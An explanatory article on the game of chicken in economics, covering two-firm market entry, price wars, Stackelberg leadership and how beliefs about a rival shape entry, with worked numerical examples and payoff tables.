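# The game of chicken between two firms: market entry, price wars and expectations about the rival

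## When is competition between two firms a game of chicken?

The game of chicken is a model of conflict in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two players each choose between acting aggressively and yielding. Each does best by being aggressive while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. Economists apply the model to markets with room for only one firm. Two firms may be thinking of entering the same small market, or two established firms may both be losing money while each waits for the other to leave. Each firm's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do.

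The name comes from a contest between two drivers who head straight at each other on a narrow road. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going loses face as the "chicken", and if neither swerves they crash.

### The payoffs

Stanford's computer science site gives the four outcomes payoffs from 0 to 3. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff for the driver who picks the row, and the second is the payoff for the driver who picks the column.

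| | Swerve | Drive straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Drive straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A game is chicken if each player ranks the four outcomes in this order, from best to worst: being aggressive while the rival yields (3), both yielding (2), yielding while the rival is aggressive (1) and both being aggressive (0). Shor (2005) scores the same outcomes 1, 0, −1 and −100. This is still chicken because the ranking is the same, although the much lower score for a crash, when both are aggressive, changes how much risk a sensible driver will take.

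A player's best reply is the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does. In chicken, the best reply is to swerve if the other driver goes straight, since 1 is more than 0, and to go straight if the other driver swerves, since 3 is more than 2. Lipczynski (2017), in *Industrial Organization*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone, so each strategy is a best reply to the other. Chicken has two pure equilibria, in which the players act with certainty, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight. It has one further equilibrium in which both players follow a mixed strategy, which means they choose at random with fixed probabilities.

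### An entry game with numbers

Suppose that two identical firms, A and B, are each considering a new market. Entry has a sunk cost of 600, which a firm cannot recover by leaving. The price is a − Q, where Q is the firms' total output, and each unit costs c to make. With a − c = 60, the margin on each unit is 60 − Q. The timing follows the standard set-up in *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019). The firms decide whether to enter, learn who has entered, and then choose how much to produce.

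A firm alone in the market chooses the output q that maximizes (60 − q)q. That output is 30, which gives a margin of 30 and a profit of 900 before the entry cost and 300 after it.

If both firms have entered, each chooses its output while taking the other's as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the French economist who analysed it in 1838. Firm A maximises (60 − q_A − q_B)q_A, so its best reply is q_A = (60 − q_B)/2. Firm B's best reply is likewise q_B = (60 − q_A)/2, and both conditions hold only when each firm makes 20 units. Total output is then 40 and the margin is 20, so each firm earns 400 before the entry cost and loses 200 after it. Polo's general formula for the profit of each of n firms, ((a − c)/(n + 1))² with demand scaled as it is here, gives the same profits of 900 for a single firm and 400 for each of two.

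A firm that enters alone earns a profit of M, and if both firms enter, each loses L. Here M = 300 and L = 200.

| | B enters | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters** | −200, −200 | 300, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, 300 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to enter, A should stay out and take 0 rather than lose 200. If A expects B to stay out, A should enter. The same reasoning applies to B, so the pure equilibria are "A enters, B stays out" and "B enters, A stays out". A prefers the first, where it earns 300 instead of 0, and B prefers the second. Both are efficient for the firms, because no other cell gives one firm more without giving its rival less. Nothing in the table favours either equilibrium, because the firms are identical. A firm that is unsure what its rival will do has to weigh M, the profit from entering alone, against L, the loss if both enter. It does better to stay out if it puts the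 chance of rival entry above M/(M + L), its belief threshold.

Because the 600 is sunk, once both firms have paid it, each earns 400 by staying and nothing by leaving. Neither leaves, even if both regret entering. Exit can be a game of chicken only if leaving saves money. If the 600 were instead a yearly upkeep cost that stopped when a firm closed, the table above would describe each year's choice between staying and leaving. Rasmusen also uses the name "Chicken" for this situation, in which two firms are in a small market, "each vying to be the sole survivor".

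### Two payoffs that tie

The entry table differs from the drivers' table in one respect, the payoff to a player who yields. A driver who swerves prefers that the other swerve too, because then neither loses face to the other. But a firm that stays out of a market ordinarily earns zero there whether or not its rival enters, as Rasmusen (2001) observes in *Notes on Item 30*.

The tie does not change the best replies, because each one depends only on how a firm's two actions compare against a given action of the rival. If the rival yields, aggression earns the firm 300 and yielding earns it 0; if the rival is aggressive, aggression loses 200 and yielding still earns 0. The best replies are therefore the same as the drivers'. For firms, the most useful definition of chicken is based on these replies: a firm does best to yield to an aggressive rival and to be aggressive toward one that yields,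 and mutual aggression is the worst result for both.

The tie does change the value of a truce. Two drivers who both swerve score 4 between them, the same total as when only one swerves, but two firms that both stay out forgo the 300 that either could have earned by entering alone. A pact for both to stay out is therefore worth nothing to them. A useful pact has to name the firm that enters, and the other firm will want something in return.

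The tie also puts entry on the border between chicken and another game. If mutual yielding pays less than yielding to an aggressor, chicken becomes the game that *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* calls Leader. Joseph Farrell's model of entry is a game of this kind, since a firm that stays out gains something if its rival enters and nothing if both stay out. Rasmusen considers this a special assumption and suggests it would be justified if the two firms also competed in a second market, where a rival that entered the first would have higher costs. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, compared the payoffs to the "battle of the sexes", in which a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. The label is not very important, because in Farrell's version too, each firm wants exactly one entrant and wants to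 be that entrant.

Firms that already share a market usually care whether the rival holds back, so the strict ordering returns. Suppose two firms face the same demand and unit cost as before, and each must commit a season ahead to producing either 10 units or 30. If both choose 10, the margin is 40 and each earns 400. If one chooses 30 and the other 10, the margin falls to 20, and the large producer earns 600 while the small one earns 200. If both choose 30, total output is 60, the margin falls to zero and both earn nothing. These payoffs are exactly 200 times the drivers' scores. The example depends on limiting the firms to these two quantities. If they could choose any quantity, the game would no longer be chicken, and each would produce 20 units, the only equilibrium of the Cournot game.

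### Where the mutual loss comes from

Most of each firm's loss of 200 in the entry example arises because both firms pay the fixed cost. If A and B both entered and then ran the market as a perfect cartel, they would split the monopoly profit of 900 into 450 each. Each would still lose 150, because together they would have spent 1,200 on entry. The remaining 50 of each firm's loss is due to rivalry. As Cournot competitors, the firms sell 40 units instead of 30, which reduces their joint profit before entry costs from 900 to 800.

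Rivalry can do far more damage than that. If each firm enters with the capacity to sell 30 units, the quantity that maximizes a monopolist's profit, and sells them all, the price falls to unit cost and each firm loses its whole 600. The firms lose the same amount if they sell identical products and undercut each other until the price equals unit cost, which economists call Bertrand competition. Stiglitz (1987) notes that under this kind of competition, two firms are enough to produce the competitive outcome.

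| How two entrants would compete | Profit of each before entry cost | After entry cost of 600 | Entry costs that make the game chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cartel | 450 | −150 | between 450 and 900 |
| Cournot (outputs) | 400 | −200 | between 400 and 900 |
| Bertrand (prices, identical products) | 0 | −600 | between 0 and 900 |

The last column implies that the more fiercely two entrants would compete, the wider the range of markets in which entry is a game of chicken. Under Bertrand competition, even an entry cost of 10 is enough, because two firms would earn nothing to cover it. Polo's survey of oligopoly models finds more generally that tougher competition after entry lowers the number of firms a market can support.

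Competition hurts profits less when the firms' products differ. In one model from Polo's survey, firms set prices for goods that are partial substitutes, with a parameter γ that is 0 for unrelated goods and approaches 1 for near-identical ones. With demand scaled as in the entry example, a monopolist again earns 900. When γ is one half, two firms earn about 533 each, so at an entry cost of 600 each loses about 67 and the game is still chicken. When γ is one quarter, they earn about 705 each, and both can enter at a profit.

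Deliberate pricing below cost is different, because a firm chooses that loss and can stop it at any time. Suppose A and B have both entered and each puts 35 units on the market. Total output is 70 and the price is 10 below unit cost, so each firm loses 350 on its sales, in addition to the entry cost it has already spent. In an example from Economics Help's *Entry of new firms into a market*, an incumbent and an entrant each make £1 if the incumbent accepts the entry. If the incumbent starts a price war, it loses £3 and the entrant loses £4. In a single encounter, an incumbent does better to accept a rival that has already entered. A price war makes sense as a move in chicken only if the firm that cuts its price expects the other to give way, now or later.

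### The contrast with the prisoner's dilemma

Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the game people often use to describe any damaging price war. *Game theory in models of pedestrian room evacuation (2013)* compares the two payoff orderings, which differ only in the order of the two worst outcomes. The worst outcome in chicken is mutual aggression, while in the prisoner's dilemma it is yielding to an aggressor.

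That exchange changes how a firm should reason. Lipczynski's textbook shows this with two Cournot competitors who choose between a low output, half of what a monopolist would make, and the higher Cournot output. With the demand and costs of the entry example, these outputs are 15 and 20. If both firms produce 15, each earns 450. If one produces 20 and the other 15, the first earns 500 and the second 375. If both produce 20, each earns 400. Producing 20 is a dominant strategy because it earns more whether the rival produces 15 (500 rather than 450) or 20 (400 rather than 375). A forecast of the rival's output would therefore not change the firm's choice.

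| A firm's payoff from | Drivers | Entry example | Output of 10 or 30 | Output of 15 or 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression against a yielding rival | 3 | 300 | 600 | 500 |
| Mutual yielding | 2 | 0 | 400 | 450 |
| Yielding to an aggressor | 1 | 0 | 200 | 375 |
| Mutual aggression | 0 | −200 | 0 | 400 |
| **Game** | chicken | chicken, with a tie | chicken | prisoner's dilemma |

The last two columns describe the same market, with the same customers and costs, and differ only in how much a firm can expand. If one firm expands modestly, margins stay high enough that its rival does best to expand too, but a very large expansion leaves margins so low that the rival does better to shrink. Whether two firms are playing chicken therefore depends as much on the options available to them as on the industry.

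### How the example stops being chicken

Changing the entry cost can stop the game from being chicken. At a cost of 300, a firm earns 600 if it enters alone and 100 if both enter, so it should enter whatever it expects its rival to do. At a cost of 1,000, a firm loses 100 even as a monopolist, so it should stay out whatever it expects. Its best choice depends on the rival only when the cost is between 400 and 900. Entry is dominant in the low-cost case, but the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms prefer earning 100 each to earning nothing if both stay out. SERC's *Big Players in a Small Market*, a classroom exercise in which two companies with $1 million each decide whether to enter a town's market, includes a case of this kind, where an even split of revenue makes entry the dominant choice.

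Growth in demand works like a fall in the entry cost. With constant unit costs, profits before the entry cost rise in proportion to the number of customers, so entry depends on the entry cost relative to the size of the market, as Polo points out. If the entry cost stays at 600 and the market grows by half, two firms earn exactly 600 each before paying it, and with any further growth both can enter at a profit. If the market shrinks below two thirds of its original size, it cannot support even one firm. Polo also finds that each firm earns less as the number of firms rises across a wide range of models, including those with Cournot, price-setting and colluding firms. Whenever a second firm lowers profits, there are entry costs that one firm could cover alone but two could not, so chicken does not depend on the straight-line demand of the example.

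Tougher competition can stop a game from being chicken. In *Entry*, Rasmusen (1999) describes two firms that each choose whether to innovate, at a cost of 1, or imitate the other for free. If both can earn good profits from the new product, an innovator gets 1 and a firm that imitates it gets 2. If both try to imitate, there is nothing to copy and both get 0. Rasmusen calls this a version of chicken. The firm that refuses to pay for research is the aggressor, and the payoffs tie in the same place as in the entry example, since an innovator gets 1 whatever the other firm does. If imitation instead leads to Bertrand competition, the innovator never recovers its cost. Each firm then prefers to imitate, regardless of what the other does, so neither innovates.

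The firms must also be fairly similar. *Identifying Effects of Multivalued Treatments* (Lee and Salanié, 2018) works through the possible combinations of profits for two potential entrants, and there are two pure equilibria, each with a different firm entering alone, only when each firm would profit alone but lose money if both entered. Suppose A's entry cost is 350 while B's remains 600. A now makes 50 even if B enters, so A enters whatever B does, and B anticipates this and stays out.

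## How do expectations decide whether a firm is aggressive?

A firm whose entry cost is far below its rival's can work out who will enter. When two firms are identical, both have the same reasons to enter or hold back, so neither can work this out and each must act on an estimate of what the other will do.

### The belief threshold

Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will enter. If A enters, it earns M with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so its expected profit is (1 − q)M − qL. Staying out earns 0. A therefore does better to enter when (1 − q)M is larger than qL, which is the same as

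q < M/(M + L).

With M = 300 and L = 200, the threshold is 300/500, or 0.6. If A thinks B will enter with probability q, A's expected profit from entering is 300 − 500q. A expects to gain 50 if it puts q at 0.5 and to lose 50 if it puts q at 0.7, so a modest change of opinion about B reverses A's decision.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to L. It stays at 0.6 if both double, but rises to 0.75 if M alone doubles to 600. In the entry example, the entry cost changes both, since M is 900 minus the cost and L is the cost minus 400. Each extra 50 of entry cost lowers the threshold by 0.1, from 0.9 at a cost of 450 to 0.1 at a cost of 850.

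The threshold also depends on how A expects the two firms to compete if both enter.

| How two entrants would compete | M | L | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cartel | 300 | 150 | 0.67 |
| Cournot (outputs) | 300 | 200 | 0.60 |
| Bertrand (prices, identical products) | 300 | 600 | 0.33 |

A needs to forecast whether B will enter and how B would then behave. If A thinks B is as likely to enter as not, A should enter when it expects Cournot competition and stay out when it expects a price war.

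The same method works when a firm's payoff from yielding depends on what the rival does. Suppose that, compared with yielding, being aggressive gains a firm G if the rival yields and loses it D if the rival is aggressive. The threshold is G/(G + D). For the drivers with payoffs from 0 to 3, G and D are both 1, so the threshold is one half. With Shor's scores, where a crash scores −100, G is 1 but D is 99, so a driver should go straight only if the chance of the other going straight is below 1 in 100.

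All this assumes a firm cares only about its average profit. A firm that could not survive a loss of 200 should want better odds before entering, and one whose managers overestimate its prospects will sometimes enter when accurate figures would justify staying out.

### Beliefs that reasoning cannot rule out

To choose a value for q, A can try to deduce what B will do from the fact that B is rational, knows that A is too, and is making the same calculation about A. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how far such deduction can go. They call an action rationalisable if it is a best reply to what the player believes the rival may do, the rival's action is a best reply to what the rival may believe about the player, and so on without end.

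In the entry game, the chain of expectations soon becomes circular. Firm A enters because it expects firm B to stay out, and it expects this because it thinks B expects A to enter. A could also stay out because it expects B to enter, believing that B expects A to stay out. A rational firm could hold either set of beliefs.

Both actions are therefore rationalisable for both firms, and any of the four cells of the table can occur. If each firm enters expecting the other to stay out, each loses 200 even though neither has reasoned incorrectly. They may also both stay out, in which case neither earns the 300.

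A Nash equilibrium therefore requires firms to be rational and to hold correct beliefs about each other. Bernheim accepts that this is sometimes reasonable, for example when the players have talked beforehand and settled on an equilibrium, or when one solution is obvious to everyone. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives of the city go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building, but a native and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious meeting place. Similarly, two identical firms have no obvious way to choose between two equilibria that each favour a different firm.

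In some other games, reasoning alone can determine the outcome. With two players, the rationalisable actions are those left after eliminating every action that is worse than some alternative whatever the rival does, then repeating the process on the actions that remain. This determines the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma and of the entry game in which A's cost is 350 and B's is 600. In chicken, neither firm has an action that is worse whatever the rival does, so the process eliminates nothing.

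Two Cournot competitors who may choose any output can deduce what each other will produce. Neither has reason to produce more than 30, the monopoly output. A firm whose rival makes at most 30 should make at least 15. If the rival makes at least 15, the firm should make at most 22.5, so the rival should make at least 18.75. The range keeps narrowing until only 20 remains. Bernheim shows that this reasoning works for two firms but fails for three or more. Two rivals might produce 30 each, which would justify the third firm in producing nothing. The lower limit therefore never rises above zero, and every output from 0 to 30 is rationalisable, meaning that a rational firm might choose it. He adds that the extreme outputs need extreme and perhaps improbable beliefs. Rationalisability does not show how likely each output is.

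### Leaders and followers

An older approach starts from a firm's belief about how its rival will *react*. The English economist Arthur Bowley analysed two-firm markets in this way in the 1920s, and economists now call such a belief a conjectural variation. Write x_A and x_B for the two outputs, and let v be the number of units by which A expects B to change its output when A makes one more. A then expects total output to rise by 1 + v, which reduces the margin on everything A sells. Its best output satisfies

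60 − x_A − x_B = (1 + v)x_A.

The more a firm expects its rival to give way, the more it produces. If both firms hold the same conjecture v, each produces 60/(3 + v). With v = 0, neither expects a reaction, and both make the Cournot output of 20. With v = 1, each expects the other to match any expansion, and both make 15, as a cartel would. With v = −1, each expects the other to offset any expansion with an equal cut, and both make 30, which eliminates their profits.

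In *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), first published in German in 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg examined which firm gives way. Suppose that A, the leader, fixes its output first and that B, the follower, sees it and makes its best reply, (60 − x_A)/2. A's margin is then also (60 − x_A)/2, and its profit is x_A(60 − x_A)/2, which is highest at 30 units. B then produces 15 units and the margin is 15, so before any fixed costs A earns 450 and B earns 225. If neither leads, each earns the Cournot profit of 400.

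Each firm would like to be the leader. If both commit to 30 units, each expecting the other to follow with 15, total output is 60 and neither earns anything. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996) study a general form of this table of four outcomes in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*.

| | B leads with 30 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A leads with 30** | 0, 0 | 450, 225 |
| **A waits** | 225, 450 | 400, 400 |

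This is chicken in the strict sense, without the tie in the entry example, because 450, 400, 225 and 0 fall in the same order as the drivers' payoffs. Leading earns a firm 50 more than waiting if the rival waits, and 225 less if the rival leads. The belief threshold is therefore 50/(50 + 225), or 2/11, so A should lead only if it thinks the chance that B will lead is below about 18 per cent. A needs to be much surer here than in the entry game that its rival will hold back. Schelling had recognized that fear of what he called a "Stackelberg war" might keep a firm from committing itself, though he did not solve the game.

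Uncertainty about how much a leading rival would produce makes waiting even more attractive. Suppose that B, when it leads, is equally likely to make 20 or 40 units instead of a certain 30. A's average profit from also leading with 30 is still zero. But if A waits, it can adjust its output to B's, earning 400 when B makes 20 units and 100 when B makes 40. Its average profit from waiting is therefore 250 instead of 225, and the threshold falls from 2/11 to 1/6.

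Costs also affect the thresholds. If A's unit cost is 6 higher than B's, A's threshold drops to about 0.15 and B's rises to about 0.21, by the formulas of van Damme and Hurkens. The high-cost firm gains less if it succeeds in leading and is left worse off if both firms try to lead. A therefore needs more confidence than B before it leads, and van Damme and Hurkens argue on these grounds that the low-cost firm will be the leader.

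Stackelberg did not expect a lasting settlement between equal firms. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, quote his view that the firm that gives in will eventually try again to dominate, and the struggle will resume. He used the term "Bowley duopoly" for the case in which both firms try to lead. Its weakness as an equilibrium is that both firms' expectations are wrong, since each plans for its rival to produce 15 but the rival produces 30.

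Wako and Ohta describe a setting in which both firms might still keep leading. Two retailers buy from the same producer, and the producer sells more when competition between them removes the retail margin. If the gap between the highest price buyers would pay and the producer's unit cost is 60, the producer earns 900 before rebates when both retailers lead and 675 when one follows. It can therefore afford to compensate the retailers for the margin they lose. Wako and Ohta point to the Japanese food maker Ajinomoto and the brewer Asahi, which paid retailers rebates worth between 3.5 and 9 per cent of sales. These payments fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because producers have other reasons to offer rebates.

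### Why the order of moves matters

Conjectures about a rival's reaction have a basic flaw as a theory of behaviour. If two firms choose their outputs once and at the same time, neither can react to the other, so a belief that the rival will react is false. If one firm can react, the analyst has to specify what that firm sees and when it chooses.

In the leadership example, a follower cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader makes. Suppose both firms expect this response from their rival, so that v = −1/2. The formula for conjectural variations then gives each firm an output of 24 units and a profit of 288. In the table, however, two firms that both expect the other to follow make 30 units each and earn nothing. The results differ because in the formula each firm adjusts to the output its rival is actually producing, while in the table each fixes its output before it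 knows the rival's. The conjecture is the same in both cases, so knowing it is not enough to tell which result applies.

In *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman conclude from a different game that the timing of decisions and what firms know when they make them matter as much as whether they compete in prices or quantities. Two firms with identical products first build capacity, then see each other's capacity, and then set prices. Price competition alone would leave them with no profit, but under the paper's assumptions about demand and costs, the only equilibrium is the Cournot outcome.

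In 1990, Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky modelled leadership by making the choice of when to produce part of the game. In one version, each firm may either fix its output in the first period or wait until the second, when it can see any output its rival has already fixed. Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa (2009) recount in *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game* that this version has three pure equilibria: two in which one firm leads and the other follows, and one in which both commit to 20 units in the first period. Hamilton and Slutsky thought the last one less plausible, because waiting is never worse for a firm than committing to 20 units and is sometimes better.

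In the other version of the game, the firms first announce only the period in which they will produce. If both announce the first period, they know this before they choose their outputs, so they make 20 units each and avoid a war. When its rival announces the first period, a firm earns 400 by also announcing the first and 225 by announcing the second. When its rival announces the second, the firm earns 450 by announcing the first and 400 by announcing the second. Announcing the first period is therefore more profitable whatever a firm expects its rival to do, so the game is no longer chicken. The leadership table is chicken only because a leader must fix its output at 30 units before it knows whether its rival is doing the same.

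The theoretical paper *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) finds that firms competing in quantities usually choose simultaneously, and that one firm leads only under fairly restrictive conditions. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, tested the version with announcements in an experiment, and a substantial proportion of their subjects chose the second period although theory predicts the first. Matsumura and colleagues cite experiments in which the leader–follower outcome was rare and the Cournot outcome common.

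Matsumura and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern by adding a small cost of producing early, such as the cost of storing the goods. The game then has a mixed equilibrium as well as the two with a leader. If early production costs 1 in the example, each firm in the mixed equilibrium produces early with a probability of about 0.71, and makes about 21 units when it does. As the cost shrinks towards zero, the firms' behaviour in this equilibrium approaches the Cournot outcome. Identical firms also use the same strategy in the mixed equilibrium, so it may better describe players who have no way of deciding who should lead. But subjects could also have produced Cournot outputs for other reasons, such as a dislike of being exploited.

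### When expected aggression provokes aggression

In the games so far, a firm that expects aggression produces less or stays away, but many firms respond to an aggressive rival by fighting harder. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, separate the two cases by how one firm's aggression changes the profit its rival would make from a little more aggression of its own. The firms' actions are strategic substitutes if that extra profit falls and strategic complements if it rises.

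In the entry example, outputs are substitutes. One more unit from B adds 60 − x_A − 2x_B to B's profit, so each unit A adds makes expansion less attractive to B.

Prices usually work the other way, since a firm that expects its rival to cut its price should cut its own. Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, use a model in which two firms sell different but competing products. Suppose, with numbers like those in the entry example and no production costs, that A charges p_A, B charges p_B, and A sells 60 − p_A + p_B/2 units. A's best price is then 30 + p_B/4. If A expects B to charge 40, it should charge 40 too, and if it expects B to cut to 20, it should cut to 35. B's lower price takes customers from A, so A would earn a high price on fewer sales.

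Chicken requires strategic substitutes, but the rival's aggression must also turn a firm's gain from being aggressive into a loss. Otherwise, the firm's expectations about the rival don't change what it does. In the entry game, the gain falls from 300 when the rival yields to −200 when the rival is aggressive. In the leadership example, it falls from 50 to −225. In the prisoner's dilemma with outputs of 15 and 20, it falls only from 50 to 25, so the firm expands in either case.

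When the firms' actions are strategic complements, the threshold is reversed. If expectations affect a firm's choice at all, it is aggressive when it thinks its rival is likely to be aggressive and restrained when it thinks this is unlikely. Two firms that both intend to stay in a market may therefore push each other's prices down, and neither has any reason to respond to a price cut by raising its own price. A price war can still be a game of chicken if a firm can also leave the market.

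Bulow and colleagues show that quantities can be either substitutes or complements, and so can prices, depending on demand. For instance, they find that quantities are complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage.

Whether it helps a firm to look tough depends on whether firms compete in outputs or prices. Bagwell and Wolinsky consider a government subsidy that makes an exporting firm more aggressive. If the firms compete in outputs, the foreign rival produces less, which helps the subsidised firm. If they compete in prices, the rival cuts its price too, which hurts the subsidised firm. Some economists conclude that such simple models are too fragile to guide policy. Others, as Bagwell and Wolinsky report, think that the output model describes investment in capacity and the price model describes day-to-day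 pricing. On this second view, a firm should build a smaller factory if it expects its rival to build a large one, but it should hold a sale if it expects its rival to hold one.

### Mistaken beliefs that last

Experience may not correct a firm that misjudges its market or its rival, because what the firm observes depends partly on what it and its rival do. Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel (2004) review several models of such mistakes in *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game*. One is Alan Kirman's 1975 model, in which neither of two firms realises that its sales depend on the other's actions. Each firm keeps revising its estimates from its own results, but the two can still settle on false beliefs that their results appear to confirm.

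This example applies a model by Daniel Léonard and Kazuo Nishimura to the demand from the entry example. Suppose A thinks buyers will take 20 per cent more at every price than they really will, while B knows the true demand. After each season, each firm sees the market price but not its rival's output, which it infers from the price. The market settles with A making 22.5 units and B making 18.75, at a margin of 18.75. At that margin, A believes buyers took 49.5 units in all, so it concludes that B made 27. Given A's beliefs about demand, its best reply to 27 is the 22.5 it already makes. The price is what A expected, so it has no reason to revise its beliefs.

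A earns about 422 when it overestimates demand, more than the 400 it would earn if it understood the market, and B earns about 352. A's mistake leads it to produce more, and B, which reads the situation correctly, produces less. If both firms make the same mistake, each earns about 374.

A never corrects its error because it never sees B's output. A trade report with sales figures would reveal the mistake, and Bischi and colleagues also assume that the firms don't try to learn the true demand. In their extension, each firm's costs depend on its rival's output, so a firm's best reply first rises and then falls as the rival expands. Misjudged demand can then create several steady states, some far from the true equilibrium, and the firms' starting outputs determine which one they reach. That result depends on a rather special pattern of costs.

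A firm that stays out of a market has even less chance to discover that it has misjudged its rival. Suppose that entry costs each firm 350 and that B is already in the market. If A entered, the two would compete as Cournot firms and A would earn 50. But A believes that B would start a price war in which A would lose the whole 350, so it stays out. B keeps a monopoly profit of 550, and A never sees how B would have responded.

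## What happens when both enter a market with room for one?

A firm that stays out because it misjudges its rival leaves that rival a monopoly. If it makes the opposite mistake and both firms enter, each loses 200 in the entry example. Two identical firms can't rule out both entering if they choose at the same time and have no way to agree on which should enter. How often both enter depends on each firm's probability of entering, which the mixed equilibrium specifies.

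### The mixed equilibrium of the entry example

A firm will leave its choice to chance only if entering and staying out have the same expected payoff. They do when its rival enters with a probability equal to the belief threshold, so each firm enters with probability 0.6 in the mixed equilibrium.

The firms choose independently, so both enter with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. The cost to society also depends on consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. With straight-line demand, this is half the square of total output, or 450 when a monopolist sells 30 units and 800 when Cournot competitors sell 40.

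| Outcome | Probability | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter | 0.36 | −400 | 800 | 400 |
| Exactly one enters | 0.48 | 300 | 450 | 750 |
| Neither enters | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **504** | **504** |

If one firm were certain to enter and the other to stay out, total surplus would be 750. Leaving entry to chance reduces it by 246 on average. The firms together lose 300, the profit a single entrant would have earned. Consumers do slightly better than under a certain monopoly (504 on average, against 450) because two sellers sometimes compete.

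In the mixed equilibrium, A's probability of entry must make B indifferent between entering and staying out, so it depends on B's payoffs and not on A's own. Suppose A's entry cost rises to 650 while B's stays at 600. A now gains 250 if it enters alone and loses 250 if both enter, so it is indifferent only if B enters with probability 0.5. B's payoffs haven't changed, so A must still enter with probability 0.6. The firm with the higher cost now enters more often than its rival, which is hard to believe of real firms that know about the difference. The mixed equilibrium is more convincing when the firms look alike to each other.

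### Where the monopoly profit goes

The firms' average profit is zero because the expected gain from one firm entering alone (0.48 × 300 = 144) equals the expected joint loss from both entering (0.36 × 400 = 144). Economists call this rent dissipation, because the firms use up a monopoly's profit in the contest to obtain it. For this reason, in 1975 the legal scholar Richard Posner proposed counting monopoly profit as part of the social cost of monopoly, along with the usual harm from high prices.

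The game of "grab the dollar" models entry when firms can try again after a round in which neither enters. A dollar lies on a table, and in each round two players decide whether to reach for it. A player who grabs alone keeps the dollar. If both grab, each loses a dollar and the game ends, and if neither does, they play another round. In the symmetric equilibrium, each grabs with probability one half in every round. Fudenberg and Tirole (1987), in *Understanding Rent Dissipation*, used this kind of game theory to study how much of a monopoly's profit such contests use up.

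The extra rounds do not raise the firms' expected profits. A firm that waits gets another round only if its rival also waits, and its expected profit in that round is again zero. With the numbers of the entry example, each firm enters with probability 0.6 in every round until at least one has entered. One firm ends up in the market with probability 4/7, and both do with probability 3/7. If the rounds follow each other quickly, average total surplus rises from 504 to 600 because the market no longer goes unserved, but the firms still earn nothing on average.

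So Posner's assumption about the firms holds in this model, but the loss to society need not equal the monopoly profit. In the one-round Cournot case the loss is 246, less than the profit of 300, because some of what the firms lose goes to consumers. Under Bertrand competition the loss is greater than the profit. Elberfeld and Wolfstetter (1996), in *A Dynamic Model of Bertrand Competition with Entry*, analyse firms that enter at the same time and then compete in price. With the demand and costs used here, each of two firms enters with probability one third, so nobody enters four times in nine. Average surplus is 400, which is 350 less than with one sure entrant.

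More potential entrants make this worse. Elberfeld and Wolfstetter prove that each additional one makes an empty market more likely and competition less likely, because every firm becomes more reluctant to enter. A third potential entrant cuts average surplus in the Bertrand example from 400 to about 325. They cite Nti's earlier finding that more potential entrants raise welfare under Cournot competition with straight-line demand, but that does not hold here, where a third firm cuts the Cournot figure from 504 to about 419. They also conclude that in procurement, the buyer may do better to limit the number of firms it invites if preparing a bid is expensive.

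Firms that can see each other move and respond at once are unlikely to both enter, but they can still waste the profit by investing too early. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study two firms that each choose when to adopt a new technology. If going first is worth more than going second, each firm has a reason to move slightly earlier than its rival. This brings the first adoption forward until the first firm earns no more than the second. If the gain from going first is small enough, the two firms can also settle on both adopting late. With more than two firms, the payoffs need not become equal.

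### Repeated entry and exit

A market with room for several firms can fill up in stages, and firms that entered by mistake can leave. Dixit and Shapiro (1986), in *Entry dynamics with mixed strategies*, analysed this kind of entry among identical firms that later compete in quantities. Vettas (1996), in *Entry, Exit and Coordination with Mixed Strategies*, extended the approach and found that a place in the market becomes more valuable as the number of firms already there rises, until the market is full, even though each extra firm lowers current profits. This is because a market with room left attracts outsiders who can't agree on which of them should enter, and too many may arrive at once. That risk ends when the market is full, since it no longer attracts entrants.

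Kultti and Ylä-Nikkilä (2025), in *Entry and exit*, calculate how long it takes for the number of firms in a market to adjust when firms decide at random whether to be in it. The firms are Cournot competitors that pay a fixed cost in every period they are active. When the cost rises, each firm already in the market decides at random whether to stay. When it falls, every firm that might want to be in the market decides at random whether to take part. The firms repeat these random decisions until exactly as many are active as can break even.

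| | Exit, from 5 firms to 2 | Entry, from 2 to 5, 22 candidates | Entry, from 2 to 5, 42 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected periods to reach the new number | 2.97 | 5.00 | 5.37 |
| Share of time with too few firms | 43% | 58% | 58% |
| Average consumer surplus, relative to the new equilibrium | 105% | 89% | 89% |
| Average surplus by the paper's measure | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The same, with firms' revenue included | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
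| Surplus in the new equilibrium | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

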